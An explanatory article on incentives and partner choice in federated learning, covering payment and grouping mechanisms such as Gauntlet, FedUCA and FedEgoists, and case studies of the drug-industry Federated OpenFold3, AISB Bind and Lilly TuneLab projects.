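Some organisations have too little data, or data too different from the others', to contribute usefully to training. *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes selling them the finished model and using the money to pay the organisations that train it. Organisations that would otherwise have free-ridden therefore pay for the model.

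Their analysis of a simple linear model shows when a new participant helps. If all *K* participants have *D* records each, the error on new data is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{N}{KD} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\sigma^2,$$

where *N* reflects random errors in the data and the number of features, and σ² measures how much the participants differ. Suppose *N* is 1,000 and σ² is 1. Two hospitals with 500 records each reduce their error from 2 to 1.5 by training together. Two with 2,000 records each increase it from 0.5 to 0.75, because each already had enough data and the other's patients are different. When participants have different amounts of data, the error can rise and then fall as more of them join.

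In experiments on a hardware prototype, the mechanism achieved up to 352% more total welfare than existing mechanisms and reduced the extra money needed for incentives by up to 93%. These are best-case figures. The option to buy still makes sense for consortia because it brings in outside money without requiring every user of the model to supply data.

### Gauntlet: paying for updates that reduce the loss

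Some systems already pay anonymous participants. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) used one called Gauntlet to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, as described in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. Anyone with an internet connection could join without approval or identification. Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in tokens for contributing machine-learning models and evaluating those of others. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) put the network's market value at about $2.12 billion.

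Participants train on public text and publish an update in every round. A validator, which plays part of the coordinator's role, applies an update Δ to the current model θ in a small step, β, and measures how much the loss *L* falls on a random sample of text:

$$\text{score} = L(\theta) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta).$$

These scores vary widely from round to round, and the validator has time to test only five participants per round. It therefore ranks those five and updates a long-term rating for each, much as chess ratings change after wins and losses.

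Because the updates are public, a participant could copy somebody else's, or register twice and send the same update under both names. To detect this, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own portion of text to train on in every round. The validator records +1 if the participant's update reduces the loss more on the assigned text than on other text, and −1 if it does not, and keeps a running average. An honest participant's average becomes positive, while a copier's stays near zero. The final score is this average multiplied by the rating, so copying earns very little.

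The validator also checks many more participants in ways that take less computation. An update must arrive on time and in the right format, and the participant must send a few of its model's parameters to show that its copy is up to date. Each failure cuts the running average by a quarter.

Each participant's payment is proportional to the square of the gap between its score and the lowest score. A participant 2 points above the lowest score therefore has a weight of 4 in the payments. If it splits its computers between two accounts that are each 1 point above, its total weight falls to 1 + 1 = 2. This discourages participants from registering twice, which is profitable under the Shapley value.

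Each of the 20,000 training rounds combined the updates of the 15 highest-scoring participants. The finished model did about as well as one trained conventionally for the same number of steps. It scored 59.2% on easy science questions, where the conventional model scored 58.9%, and both scored 51.0% on a test of common-sense reasoning. It learned faster than the conventional model in the first half of the run, which suggests that the payments led participants to process more text than the standard software required. The model in *Covenant-72B* (2026), trained with the same system, is 60 times as large.

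Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful participant might go undetected or do damage with a single bad update before its score falls. They limit the damage by scaling all updates to the same size.

Gauntlet's checks work because the validator has the same text as the participants, so it can assign text to each participant and then measure whether they trained on it. Because the text is public, publishing the updates reveals nothing confidential. In federated learning between hospitals, however, the coordinator cannot assign a hospital's records or test an update on them, and publishing the update might expose patients' information.

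The coordinator could still pay for improvements on a separate test set, but a hospital can submit an update that improves the model without doing any new training. For example, resubmitting the joint model's last change may well reduce the loss and earn a payment. Gauntlet would catch this by comparing the update's effect on assigned and unassigned text, but the hospital's coordinator can't make that comparison because it has no assigned records.

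## Choosing partners among competitors

Rewards and payments can persuade an organisation to contribute more, but organisations can also choose whom to train with. An organisation may turn down a partner whose data are too different from its own to help, or one that competes for the same customers. Helping a competitor costs the organisation money even if contributing data is free.

### Partners with different data

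Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, worked out when participants gain by leaving a group. In the simplest case, each hospital wants to estimate an average for its own patients, such as the length of a stay. Its own estimate is imprecise if it has few records. A joint estimate is more precise, but it partly describes other hospitals' patients. If *M* hospitals with *n* records each average their estimates, the expected squared error for each is

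$$\frac{\mu_e}{Mn} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\sigma^2,$$

where μ<sub>e</sub> measures the random variation among one hospital's patients and σ² measures how much the hospitals' true averages differ. A hospital on its own has an error of μ<sub>e</sub>/*n*, so joining helps only if *n* is less than μ<sub>e</sub>/σ². Donahue and Kleinberg use the values 10 and 1. Hospitals with fewer than ten records each should then all work together, and hospitals with more should all work alone.

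It gets more complicated when hospitals have different amounts of data. Suppose A and B have 5 records each and C has 25:

| Groups | A's error | B's error | C's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| A with B, C alone | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| B with C, A alone | 2.00 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| All three together | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

C would like one small hospital to join it, but B would rather join A because C's 25 records would dominate a joint estimate. If all three work together, C does better by leaving. The only arrangement that lasts is for A and B to work together and C to work alone. Game theorists call such an arrangement core-stable, meaning that no set of participants would all do better by forming their own group.

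Letting participants customise the result makes large groups more stable. If each hospital can mix the joint estimate with its own in the best proportion, none gains by leaving alone, but several may still gain by leaving together. For example, if three hospitals have 30 records each and a fourth has 300, the small ones have an error of 0.280 in the full group and 0.278 in a group of their own. If each hospital can instead choose a separate weight for every other hospital's model, the full group is best for everyone. However, participants then need access to one another's individual models, which secure aggregation hides.

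Donahue and Kleinberg assume that a hospital knows how many records it has but not how unusual its patients are. But a children's hospital knows that its patients are unusual, and it might do better training a model alone, even with very few records.

### Adjusting the weights so that participants stay

In federated learning, a participant can decide in each round whether the joint model is worth using. *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, by Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026), simulates participants that accept the joint model only if it beats their current model on their own validation data. Otherwise they keep their own model and send no update. When participants' data differ greatly, the first joint model is often worse than the local ones, so many participants reject it. The next joint model is then built from fewer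 updates and is even worse. Under federated averaging, participation was below 12% on two photograph datasets.

FedUCA adjusts the weight of each participant's update in the average to keep participants from leaving. The coordinator tells each participant its weight, which lets the participant work out the average of the others' models. For example, if a parameter is 5 in the joint model and 2 in the participant's own, which had a weight of 0.25, the others' average is (5 − 0.25 × 2) / 0.75 = 6. The participant can then calculate what the joint model would have been with any other weight (at 0.5, the parameter would be 4) and test each version on its own data. It sends the coordinator a curve showing how accuracy depends on its weight, along with the lowest accuracy it will accept. The coordinator looks for weights that meet as many of these minimums as possible.

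To leave a safety margin, the coordinator plans with several sets of weights and requires their average accuracy to meet each minimum. It then uses the average of those weights, which gives accuracy at least as high as the average accuracy because the curves bend downwards. Planning with five sets of weights instead of one raised participation from 29% to 53% on photographs in ten categories.

Participation was between 51% and 54% in all the main tests. FedUCA reached 67% accuracy on the ten kinds of photograph with the more uneven split of data, compared with 17% for federated averaging. However, federated averaging reached 48% if everyone had to take part in the first five rounds, and on one split of a harder set it came within about a percentage point of FedUCA. Yashwanth and colleagues object that compulsory rounds require money or authority. But organisations can promise by contract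 to take part in a few rounds, much like the grace period described earlier.

FedUCA depends on participants reporting their minimums honestly, because a hospital that exaggerates its minimum can pull the joint model towards its own patients. The method also does not account for the cost of taking part or any rivalry between participants.

### When a better model helps a rival

The economic models described earlier treat the joint model as a public good, but this assumption is wrong when the participants compete. If two taxi firms use a joint model to schedule their drivers, each firm's costs fall, but it also faces a rival with lower costs.

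Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, analysed this with a standard model of a market. Each firm decides how much to produce. Similarity between the two firms' services is measured by γ, which is 0 if they do not compete at all and close to 1 if customers hardly care which they use. A firm with *n* records has a cost per unit of

$$c(n) = a + \frac{b}{n^\beta},$$

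so *a* is the cost with a perfect model. A smaller β means a harder task, on which extra data remain useful for longer. In equilibrium, firm A's profit rises and falls with 2 − γ − 2*c*<sub>A</sub> + γ*c*<sub>B</sub>. Sharing therefore pays for A only if

$$2 \times (\text{fall in A's cost}) > \gamma \times (\text{fall in B's cost}).$$

Two firms with equal amounts of data both gain by sharing, however similar their services are. Suppose instead that firm A has data on 700 trips, firm B has data on 300, and β, which is lower for harder tasks, is 1. Pooling lowers B's cost by 5.4 times as much as A's, so A gains only if γ, the similarity of their services, is below 0.37. For a harder task, where β is 0.5, the limit rises to 0.47. If the firms compete by setting prices, which makes competition fiercer, the limit for the easier task is 0.35.

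The firms may still agree on a partial exchange. Tsoy and Konstantinov used a standard bargaining model and found that the smaller firm shares all its data while the larger one may share only some. If γ is 0.8 in the taxi example, B contributes all 300 trips and A contributes about 70 of its 700. In federated learning, the coordinator would have to give B a weaker model than A's. Simulations with three and four firms gave similar results. Groups were larger when products were less similar and tasks were harder.

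This may help explain why MELLODDY's drug companies worked together. All ten had large collections of data, and a company that makes better predictions early in its research does not immediately take customers from the others.

The results assume that the firms have similar kinds of data and know how much each has. If B could claim 600 trips when it had 300, A might agree to a deal that lowers A's profits.

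In some markets, customers go to the firm with the better model. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, propose a rule for such markets that keeps the firms' relative positions the same. Suppose firm A's model makes a successful offer to 60% of its visitors and firm B's to 40%, and customers divide between the firms in the same proportions. A model trained on all the firms' data would succeed 66% of the time. The rule gives A all the data and B just enough to reach 44%. Customers still divide 60 to 40, and both firms make 10% more sales.

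They tested the rule on hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia, dividing 20,000 records among two to ten imaginary firms. Profits rose by between 8% and 68%, with the largest gains when bookings were hard to predict and the firms had similar amounts of data. A firm could hide some of its records so that its rivals received less, but this raised its profit by at most 0.04% if the others were honest. When two firms did it at once, the largest gain was 1.4%.

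The rule needs a trusted party to collect the records and hand them out, which prevents a firm from claiming records it does not have. Colin-Mourre and colleagues note that other ways of running the rule might not prevent such claims. In federated learning, the records stay with the firms, so the coordinator would need another way to check what each firm claims. The rule also assumes that the firms' data differ only in amount.

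### Sending harmful updates

A competitor can go further than withholding data. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, model firms that want a good model for themselves and bad ones for everybody else:

$$\text{reward} = \text{average error of the others} - \lambda \times \text{own error}.$$

The number λ shows how much the firm cares about its own model compared with harming its rivals'.

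Suppose three firms want to estimate average demand, and their own data give 10, 12 and 14. If all are honest, the coordinator returns the average, 12. If the first firm sends 40 instead of 10, the coordinator returns 22. The first firm knows it raised the average by 10, so it subtracts 10 and gets 12, while its rivals are left with 22. MELLODDY's designers argued that a company that tampered with its data could harm its own model most, but that does not hold here because the firm can undo its own distortion.

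Dorner and colleagues show that firms often have an incentive to distort their updates so heavily that joint learning becomes useless. Every firm faces the same temptation, and none can remove the others' distortions. Dorner and colleagues also point out that adding moderate random noise is equivalent to leaving out a random part of one's data, so the coordinator may be unable to tell withholding from sabotage.

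The main proposed remedy is to use payments that penalise firms that appear to cheat. It borrows from peer prediction, a method that judges each person's report by how well it helps to predict other people's. If everybody is honest, the expected payments cancel out, so the penalties do not discourage firms from joining. When firms are estimating an average, the coordinator can send noisier results to those it suspects of cheating instead of using payments. The payments encouraged honesty in experiments with neural networks trained on handwriting and Twitter posts.

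An honest firm might still expect to pay more than the others if it knows its data are unusual. The coordinator also has to see individual updates to judge them, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

### Compensating firms for helping rivals

Rivals can also pay one another for the competitive harm. Nguyen, Van Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, study organisations that can generate artificial training data to fill gaps in their own. Generating data improves the joint model but costs computing power and helps rivals. For each pair of competitors, the one that appears to contribute less pays the other

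$$\xi \times \gamma \times (\text{difference in their local losses}),$$

where γ is the strength of their rivalry and ξ is a rate set in advance. A lower local loss counts as a larger contribution. The payments cancel out across the group if both members of each pair agree on how strongly they compete.

In simulations with ten organisations and three sets of images, stronger rivalry reduced the scheme's total benefit, measured against ordinary training without artificial data or rivalry. The benefit fell by 65% on the easiest set and by 24% on the hardest, consistent with the finding that competitors have more reason to share when tasks are hard. Under strong rivalry, the payments recovered 23% to 39% of the benefit otherwise lost to competition. They cannot recover all of it because the rate is capped so that no firm pays more than it gains from its rival's work.

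The payments are reliable only if each organisation's contribution is measured accurately. Nguyen and colleagues calculate each organisation's local loss from the number of records it has, using a curve fitted beforehand. An organisation that overstated this number would therefore appear to have a better model and receive money from its rivals.

### Groups without free-riders or rivals

A coordinator can put rivals in separate groups instead of paying them to work together. *Free-Rider and Conflict Aware Collaboration Formation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called FedEgoists. Under its two rules, a company may benefit from others only if another company benefits from it, and no company's data may help its competitors, even indirectly.

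The coordinator starts with two graphs, which are diagrams of points joined by lines. In the benefit graph, an arrow from A to C means that A's data would improve C's model, and a number on the arrow says by how much. In the competition graph, a line joins each pair of competitors. Suppose four companies have these relationships:

| Company | Its data help | Its competitor |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | B |
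| B | D | A |
| C | A and D | None |
| D | B | None |

If every company helped whomever it could, A's data would improve C's model, C's updates would improve D's, and D's would improve B's. A would then be helping its competitor through two intermediaries. The method avoids this in three steps:

1. The coordinator divides the companies into sets without competitors. A, C and D can form one set, which leaves B on its own.
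2. Within each set, it keeps companies together only if the arrows lead from each one to every other and back. A and C help each other, so they stay together. D would benefit from C but give nothing to A or C, so it has to leave.
3. It merges groups if the merger benefits somebody and breaks neither rule. B and D help each other and do not compete, so they form a group.

As a result, A trains with C, and B trains with D. The coordinator cannot merge the two pairs because A and B compete, so D cannot benefit from C's data. If A and B stopped competing, all four could train together.

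Chen and colleagues prove that any further merger of the finished groups would either break a rule or benefit no one. They therefore call the groups optimal, but the proof does not rule out a better arrangement that splits the groups and recombines their members.

The rule against free-riding is also weak. A company qualifies if it gives any measurable help to one other member, however much it receives. The rule would keep out a company with nothing to offer, but not a hospital that uses only 100 of its 1,000 records.

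### How well the groups performed

Chen and colleagues tested the method with ten simulated companies and two standard sets of photographs. They made each pair of companies competitors with a probability between 5% and 40%. In one way of splitting the data, each company had only some kinds of photograph. In the other, companies had all kinds in uneven proportions. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the range over five levels of competition:

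| Photographs and split | Alone | FedAvg within groups | FedEgoists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds, two per company | 80.5 | 36.9–63.7 | 80.7–82.5 |
| 10 kinds, uneven proportions | 61.6 | 45.0–55.7 | 62.7–66.6 |
| 100 kinds, 20 per company | 46.2 | 29.7–40.5 | 46.3–50.2 |
| 100 kinds, uneven proportions | 30.3 | 15.3–25.6 | 27.6–34.3 |

FedEgoists beat FedAvg and seven other methods of joint training, which used groups from the first two steps only. But training alone also beat all eight in every setting. FedEgoists gained at most five percentage points over training alone, often less than two, and lost almost three in one setting. More competition left fewer possible partners but did not consistently lower accuracy. These companies therefore had little to gain from most partners, and much of the method's advantage over FedAvg may come from avoiding unhelpful partners.

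The results were better on real intensive-care records from ten American hospitals, five large and five small. The models predicted which patients would die and were scored by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 50%. Chen and colleagues assumed that three pairs of large hospitals competed. Their method put two large hospitals in one group and the other eight in another. The average score was 74.8%, compared with 58.0% for training alone, 68.6% for FedAvg and 72.6% for the best other method.

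Nine of the ten hospitals did better than they would have alone, but one small hospital's score fell from 68.0% to 56.9%. The method assumes that a larger group never harms a member, so it has no step for letting this hospital leave. However, the individual scores are uncertain because they varied widely between runs, and three hospitals scored below 40% when they trained alone, which is worse than guessing.

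The method also requires a coordinator that competitors trust. Each company has to tell the coordinator who its competitors are. To draw the benefit graph, the coordinator trains a network that can produce a model for any mixture of the companies' interests, then finds the mixture that works best on each company's data. Competitors therefore have to take part in joint training before the coordinator can separate them into different groups. An industry association could run the process under confidentiality agreements, as Chen and colleagues suggest, but the groups would need to change whenever two members of a group began to compete.

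## Federated OpenFold3: five drug companies, 2025–2026

The nine drug companies in the AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network choose their partners for each project, and only the companies that take part in a project receive its model. In the first project, AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda trained OpenFold3, a model that predicts how proteins and drug molecules fit together, on structures that each company keeps secret. Apheris, which also runs the pharmacokinetics network described earlier, supplied the software and coordinated the training.

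Most drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein. A chemist who knows how a molecule sits in the pocket can alter the molecule to fit better, but determining its position by experiment is slow. Co-folding models instead predict the shape that the protein and molecule form together. Google DeepMind does not allow drug companies to use the best-known one, AlphaFold3, commercially. A consortium led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University therefore rebuilt it as OpenFold3, which anyone can use, as Science News reported in *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* when OpenFold3 launched in October 2025.

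These models learn mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 240,000 structures. Only about 10,600 of these contain an approved or experimental drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Drug companies have thousands more of their own. Apheris' *AlQuraishi lab's OpenFold3 to Be Fine-Tuned with Pharma Industry Data* (2025) announced the project. AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson were the first to commit their structures, in March 2025, and the other three companies joined that October. Apheris' *insights into the unknown federated data diversity analysis on molecular data* puts the final total at 20,167 private structures, which roughly tripled the drug-related data available for training.

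### A month on 80 GPUs

The five companies shared their whole model, whereas those in MELLODDY shared only the lower part of theirs. Each company fine-tuned the public OpenFold3, which means it continued the training on its own structures. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes almost a month of continuous training on 80 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI. Each company had 16 in its own secure environment. Apheris planned further runs, so the model it scored in September 2026 may come from a later one.

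In each round, a company adjusted the model's parameters ten times, in ten optimiser steps, and then sent an update of about 2 GB. MELLODDY exchanged gradients after every step, but OpenFold3 was too large for that. Apheris gives the network limit as "10 mb/s". Even if this means megabytes rather than megabits, an update takes more than three minutes to send.

The interval of ten steps came from earlier tests, which Apheris describes in *Advancing protein prediction with Federated Learning on NVIDIA DGX Cloud*. The engineers trained a similar model, Boltz-1, with simulated participants who had statistically similar data. With two participants using four GPUs each and combining their models every ten steps, the results were as good as those from training on pooled data. With eight participants using one GPU each, the results were worse, because each step used too few structures and the participants'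 copies of the model drifted apart. Combining every five steps solved the problem, and so did doubling the number of structures per step. When participants combined their models only every 40 steps, ordinary averaging failed completely.

They also tried OpenFold3 with two participants, one holding older public structures and the other newer ones. The average training loss was about what they expected from pooled data. Five drug companies' collections could easily differ more than these two did, so the tests only partly reproduced the conditions of a federation between companies.

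A round could not finish until all five updates had arrived. In an example from Apheris, four companies finish in two minutes and the fifth takes 24 seconds longer. Over 500 rounds, the delay adds up to more than three hours, and the other companies' 64 GPUs are idle for a sixth of the time. In early runs, network speeds varied considerably between companies, and engineers from the companies, Apheris and Amazon had to find and remove the bottleneck.

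Tang and Wong's payment rule was meant for cases like this, where one organisation slows everybody down by saving on computing. The drug companies managed without payments. Each reserved the same number of GPUs for the same month, and everyone could see who was late.

### Results on 1,056 private structures

For the test, each company set aside structures from projects that were unlikely to appear in the others' training data. There were 1,056 in total. One measure was the share of predictions with a good interface, meaning that the distances between the protein's atoms and the drug's atoms closely matched the experiment (a score of at least 0.8 out of 1). The other was the share with a correct pose, the position and orientation of the drug in the pocket. To check a pose, the software lines up the predicted pocket with the real one and calculates

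$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^2},$$

where *d<sub>i</sub>* is how far atom *i* of the drug is from its true position and *N* is the number of atoms. A pose counts as correct if the result is at most 2 ångströms, a little more than the length of a typical bond between two carbon atoms. If a molecule had three atoms that were off by 1, 1 and 3 ångströms, the RMSD would be 1.9 and the pose would just pass.

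*Nature* reported the results on 14 September 2026. The scores of the strongest public model, Boltz-2, appear in 网易's *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site NetEase (网易) that draws partly on *Nature*'s report:

| Model | Good interface | Correct pose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before fine-tuning | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Boltz-2 | about 40.9% | about 36.5% |
| Joint model of the five companies | 52.1% | 46.8% |

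On its page about the network, Apheris claims in one place that the joint model leads Boltz-2 by 11 points on both measures, and in another that it leads by 11 points for the interface and 10 for the pose. The second version matches the scores, which differ by 11.2 and 10.3 points. The joint model got the pose right for about 494 structures, fewer than half of the total, and Boltz-2 for about 385.

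To check whether some of the improvement came from newer public structures instead of the companies' data, the researchers trained a control model from the same starting point on only public structures up to November 2025. It did clearly worse than the joint model. The private data also helped with predicting how several proteins fit together in a complex, a task nobody had trained for. On 443 of these complexes, the share of good predictions rose to 62.6%, from about 40% for the public reference model.

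The test structures came from the same five companies as the training data, so the joint model had an advantage over public models that had not been trained on these companies' chemistry. The test is relevant to the members, who will use the model on similar molecules, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would perform elsewhere. According to 网易 (NetEase), the joint model had not yet been tested on public benchmarks or against the newest generation of models.

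Gabriele Corso, the chief executive of the company behind Boltz-2, found the approach plausible because his company had seen marked improvements when it fine-tuned models on drug companies' data. Before the results came out, Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, warned that OpenFold3 was only "a starting point" and that people should not expect dramatic changes in drug discovery yet.

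### What each company gained

Apheris reports that the joint model beat every version of OpenFold3 fine-tuned on a single company's structures. Its summaries of the results don't give the margin, which a company deciding whether to join would want to know.

The missing margin makes the project hard to compare with MELLODDY. By MELLODDY's measure, the joint model closed about a quarter of the gap between the original OpenFold3's scores and a perfect score, while MELLODDY's typical improvements were 4% and 2%. But MELLODDY's baseline was a model trained on the company's own data, which is harder to beat than a public model trained without private data. NetEase attributes the larger gains to a better model architecture, more mature engineering and improved algorithms. The choice of baseline probably explains some of the difference too.

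A joint model can also score higher on average over all 1,056 structures even if one company gained nothing from it. Suppose a company's own model gets 55% of the poses right on that company's test structures and 35% on the other companies'. If each company supplied a fifth of the test set, this model would average 39%, well below a joint model that scored 47% everywhere. But the company's own model would still be 8 points better on the molecules the company actually works with.

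The company could test both models on its own structures and keep the better one, as in MELLODDY, or fine-tune the joint model further. Apheris offers members software for this. The main loss would then be the cost of taking part. Industry sponsored the project, so the companies had no equivalent of the EU money that paid for much of MELLODDY's platform.

Apheris' summaries include no contribution scores and do not break down the gains or the number of structures by company. The single-company models could have provided a rough score, because they show what each company's data achieve alone. But such a score undervalues unusual data, as it did for hospital C in the earlier example.

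### Who gets the model

The contracts separate what each company brought to the project from what the project produced. The joint model's weights belong to the members that took part, and neither the network's other members nor the public receives the model. Economists would call the model a club good, which is like a public good except that the group can exclude outsiders.

The joint OpenFold3 model works for anyone with a copy, unlike MELLODDY's trunk, which needed a private head. The five companies therefore depend on contracts and security to keep outsiders from using it.

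Exclusion is only a threat if the members' model is better than what outsiders can get for free. *Nature*'s report and the NetEase article compare the members' model with models that others may soon overtake. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026), for example, presents OpenDDE, an open model that matches the accuracy of the leading proprietary system, IsoDDE, and releases its weights and training code. OpenBind, a project funded by the British government, aims to publish more than 500,000 structures of proteins with bound molecules within five years, about 25 times as many as the five companies used. It released its first data in August 2026. If such projects succeed, companies will have less reason to contribute to a private pool, although public data will not cover their own unpublished molecules.

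### Free-riding among the members

A company could enter a training cycle only once its GPUs, software and security approvals were ready; otherwise it had to wait for the next cycle. This rule keeps out a member that wants the model without paying for the computing, and it protects the others from delays. It also makes fake updates less attractive, since a company that has reserved 16 GPUs for a month saves little by leaving them idle. A company worried about leaks might still prefer to send fake updates. Apheris' account of the run describes close monitoring for technical faults but no test for fake updates.

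The companies also agreed on a common specification for the data, including file formats, quality thresholds and rules about which structures to include. 网易 calls this the hardest part of the project, because every company had its own formats and naming conventions. The others could often reuse one company's fix for an unusual file. Each company checked its own data, which nobody else could inspect. The specification prevents a careless member from spoiling the model with badly prepared structures, but a member can leave out its best structures and still pass every check.

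As in MELLODDY, a company may lose very little by withholding structures, because it can privately fine-tune the joint model on them. In one case study from Apheris' *Co-folding models that hold up on your targets*, ten structures of a single protein were enough to correct OpenFold3's predictions for that protein. The training took 20 hours on one GPU and cost less than $100. This is one example from a company that sells the software, but it suggests that a company could keep its most sensitive targets out of the pool and lose little accuracy on them.

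Apheris chose synchronous rounds, in which every company trains for the same number of steps before the models are combined, so that all would contribute equally and faster ones would not bias the result. But equal influence weakens another reason to contribute more data. If each GPU handled one structure at a time, as in the tests with Boltz-1, a company used 1,280 structures per round. A company with 2,000 structures would go through its collection in less than two rounds, and one with 8,000 in a little more than six. If the coordinator gives their updates the same weight, each structure in the smaller collection has four times as much influence as each one in the larger. MELLODDY's default rule, by contrast, gave every data point equal weight.

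Apheris' chief executive, Robin Röhm, told Science News in 2025 that each company would train on about 4,000 to 8,000 structures. The final average was 4,033 per company, so either all five were close to the minimum or some fell below it. The average doesn't show whether any company held back structures, because Röhm already expected a total of about 20,000 and some structures may have failed the quality thresholds.

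The companies still had good reasons to contribute. As in MELLODDY, the data already existed, and training on a company's data shifts the model towards the kind of chemistry that company does. With only five members, each also supplied a noticeable part of the pool. In Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025), Paul Mortenson of Astex said that contributing would help models "better reflect the challenges medicinal chemists face every day". That goal gives a company a reason to include examples of every kind of molecule it cares about, but not necessarily all the examples it has.

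The risk of a leak also seems to have been small. The researchers attacked the finished model with data reconstruction and membership inference and found no leak that an attacker could exploit. They add that an attacker would already need a molecule's full experimental structure to confirm that it was in the training data, and would therefore learn almost nothing. This is true of the structure itself, but a company that had solved the same structure might still want to know whether a rival in the group had too, because this would show that the rival was working on the same target.

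### AISB Bind

In 2026 the network started a second project, AISB Bind, to predict how tightly a molecule binds to a protein. Its four founding members are AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson, which took part in the first project, and AstraZeneca, which is new. Astex and Takeda, the other two companies in the first project, are not founding members. Chemists use this kind of model mainly to search large collections of molecules for a few that bind at all (virtual screening) and to help choose between close variants of a promising molecule (lead optimisation).

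The four companies together contribute experimental structures, precise measurements of binding strength or potency, and results from high-throughput screening, in which robots quickly test large numbers of molecules. Apheris does not say which company contributes which kind of data.

The companies in the first project could have counted structures, but AISB Bind has no such common unit. If one company brought 5,000 structures, another 50,000 precise measurements and a third a million screening results, weighting them by the number of records would give the third company 95% of the influence, even though a single screening result is rough and often shows only whether a molecule was active.

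Measuring the effect on the model is better than counting records, but it is harder when the data complement each other. Suppose structures alone would improve the model by 2 points, binding measurements alone by 10, and both together by 20, because the model can learn more from the measurements when it is also trained on structures showing how the molecules sit in their pockets. Removing the structures would lose 10 points, and removing the measurements would lose 18. These leave-one-out scores add up to 28, more than the whole improvement, whereas in the earlier example of hospitals with overlapping data they added up to less. The Shapley values add up to exactly 20, with 6 points for the structures and 14 for the measurements.

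The answer also depends on which use of the model the companies test. Screening results cover many different molecules and may help most with virtual screening, while precise measurements of similar molecules are more useful for lead optimisation. A company that supplied mainly screening data would look like a major contributor in a test of virtual screening and a minor one in a test of lead optimisation.

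Complementary data may still reduce free-riding. If only one company has a certain kind of data, it has the same reason to contribute it as a MELLODDY company with unusual assays, and the others are more likely to notice if it is missing. But each company in AISB Bind can decide separately how much of each kind to contribute, so it could supply plenty of screening results and withhold its most precise measurements.

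## Lilly TuneLab: models in exchange for data

Eli Lilly, one of the world's largest drug companies, opened the TuneLab platform in September 2025. Small biotechnology companies can use Lilly's drug-discovery models there without a fee, and in return they contribute training data through federated learning. Lilly brought finished models, so a new partner has something useful before any joint training takes place, whereas the companies that trained OpenFold3 together joined as equals.

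Many of the models predict how a small molecule behaves in the body, such as how easily it dissolves or how quickly the liver breaks it down. Others predict whether an antibody is stable and thin enough in solution to make a practical drug. Eli Lilly estimated that the data behind the models had cost over $1 billion (*Lilly launches TuneLab platform*, 2025). The data cover hundreds of thousands of molecules, far more than a start-up could test.

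### The terms

The most detailed public terms come from Revvity Signals, a software company that offers TuneLab to its existing customers. Its *TuneLab-at-Revvity Federated Learning Program* (2026) requires a company that works on small molecules to contribute at least 1,000 experimental results a year, for example from five tests on each of 200 molecules. A company that works on antibodies has to contribute the results of at least one kind of test on 125 antibodies. Old results count as well as new ones.

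Each company also signs a "Models Sharing" agreement with Lilly and gives it the experimental protocols that describe how the company runs its tests. Lilly must approve each applicant. In an April 2026 version of the same document, Revvity Signals also said that Lilly would compare these protocols with its own and decide whether the data were compatible. The July version omits this. When TuneLab opened, its head, Aliza Apple, told BioPharma Dive that a start-up also needed a small molecule or antibody in preclinical development, the stage before tests in people.

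Customers who join through Revvity Signals get the models, a year of free software and a starter pack of tokens. Predictions use up tokens, and a company that runs out can buy more, so access by this route is free only at first.

Lilly leaves the federated training to outside companies. Rhino Federated Computing provides the platform, which uses NVIDIA's federated learning software (Buntz, 2025, *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs*). Each member retrains a model on its own results in its own cloud environment, then sends the updated model to a "federation partner", an AI company that Lilly has selected. This company combines the updates, checks the joint model and sends it back to everyone. In the current version, TuneLab2.0, Tamarind Bio runs the servers that make the predictions, with a private area for each member, and Rhino still runs the federated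 learning.

About a dozen start-ups had joined by the launch, and TuneLab had more than 75 partners according to a June 2026 report. That month Axcelead became the first contract research organisation (one that carries out tests for drug companies) to join, according to PharmaNow. Much larger numbers in press releases refer to potential partners. For example, Benchling (2026), which makes laboratory software, announced that TuneLab would reach its more than 1,300 biotech customers, but each would still have to apply and contribute data.

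### An entry fee paid in data

TuneLab encourages companies to contribute data mainly by excluding those that don't. Suppose access is worth $300,000 a year to a company, and each result costs it $100 to produce and prepare. Contributing 1,000 results costs $100,000, so the company gains $200,000 by joining. Each further result costs another $100 but earns no additional access, so the company has a reason to contribute it only if it improves the model's predictions for the company's own molecules. Accuracy shaping, by contrast, would reward every further result until the company had the full joint model.

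Lilly could ask for more, but it would lose partners. Suppose there are 60 companies, and the most that each is willing to contribute ranges evenly from zero to 4,000 results. With a minimum of 1,000, 45 companies join and contribute 45,000 results. With a minimum of 2,000, only 30 join, but they contribute 60,000. The lower minimum still makes sense if Lilly cares more about the variety of molecules than the number of results. Revvity Signals similarly says that the diversity of the data depends on how many organisations take part.

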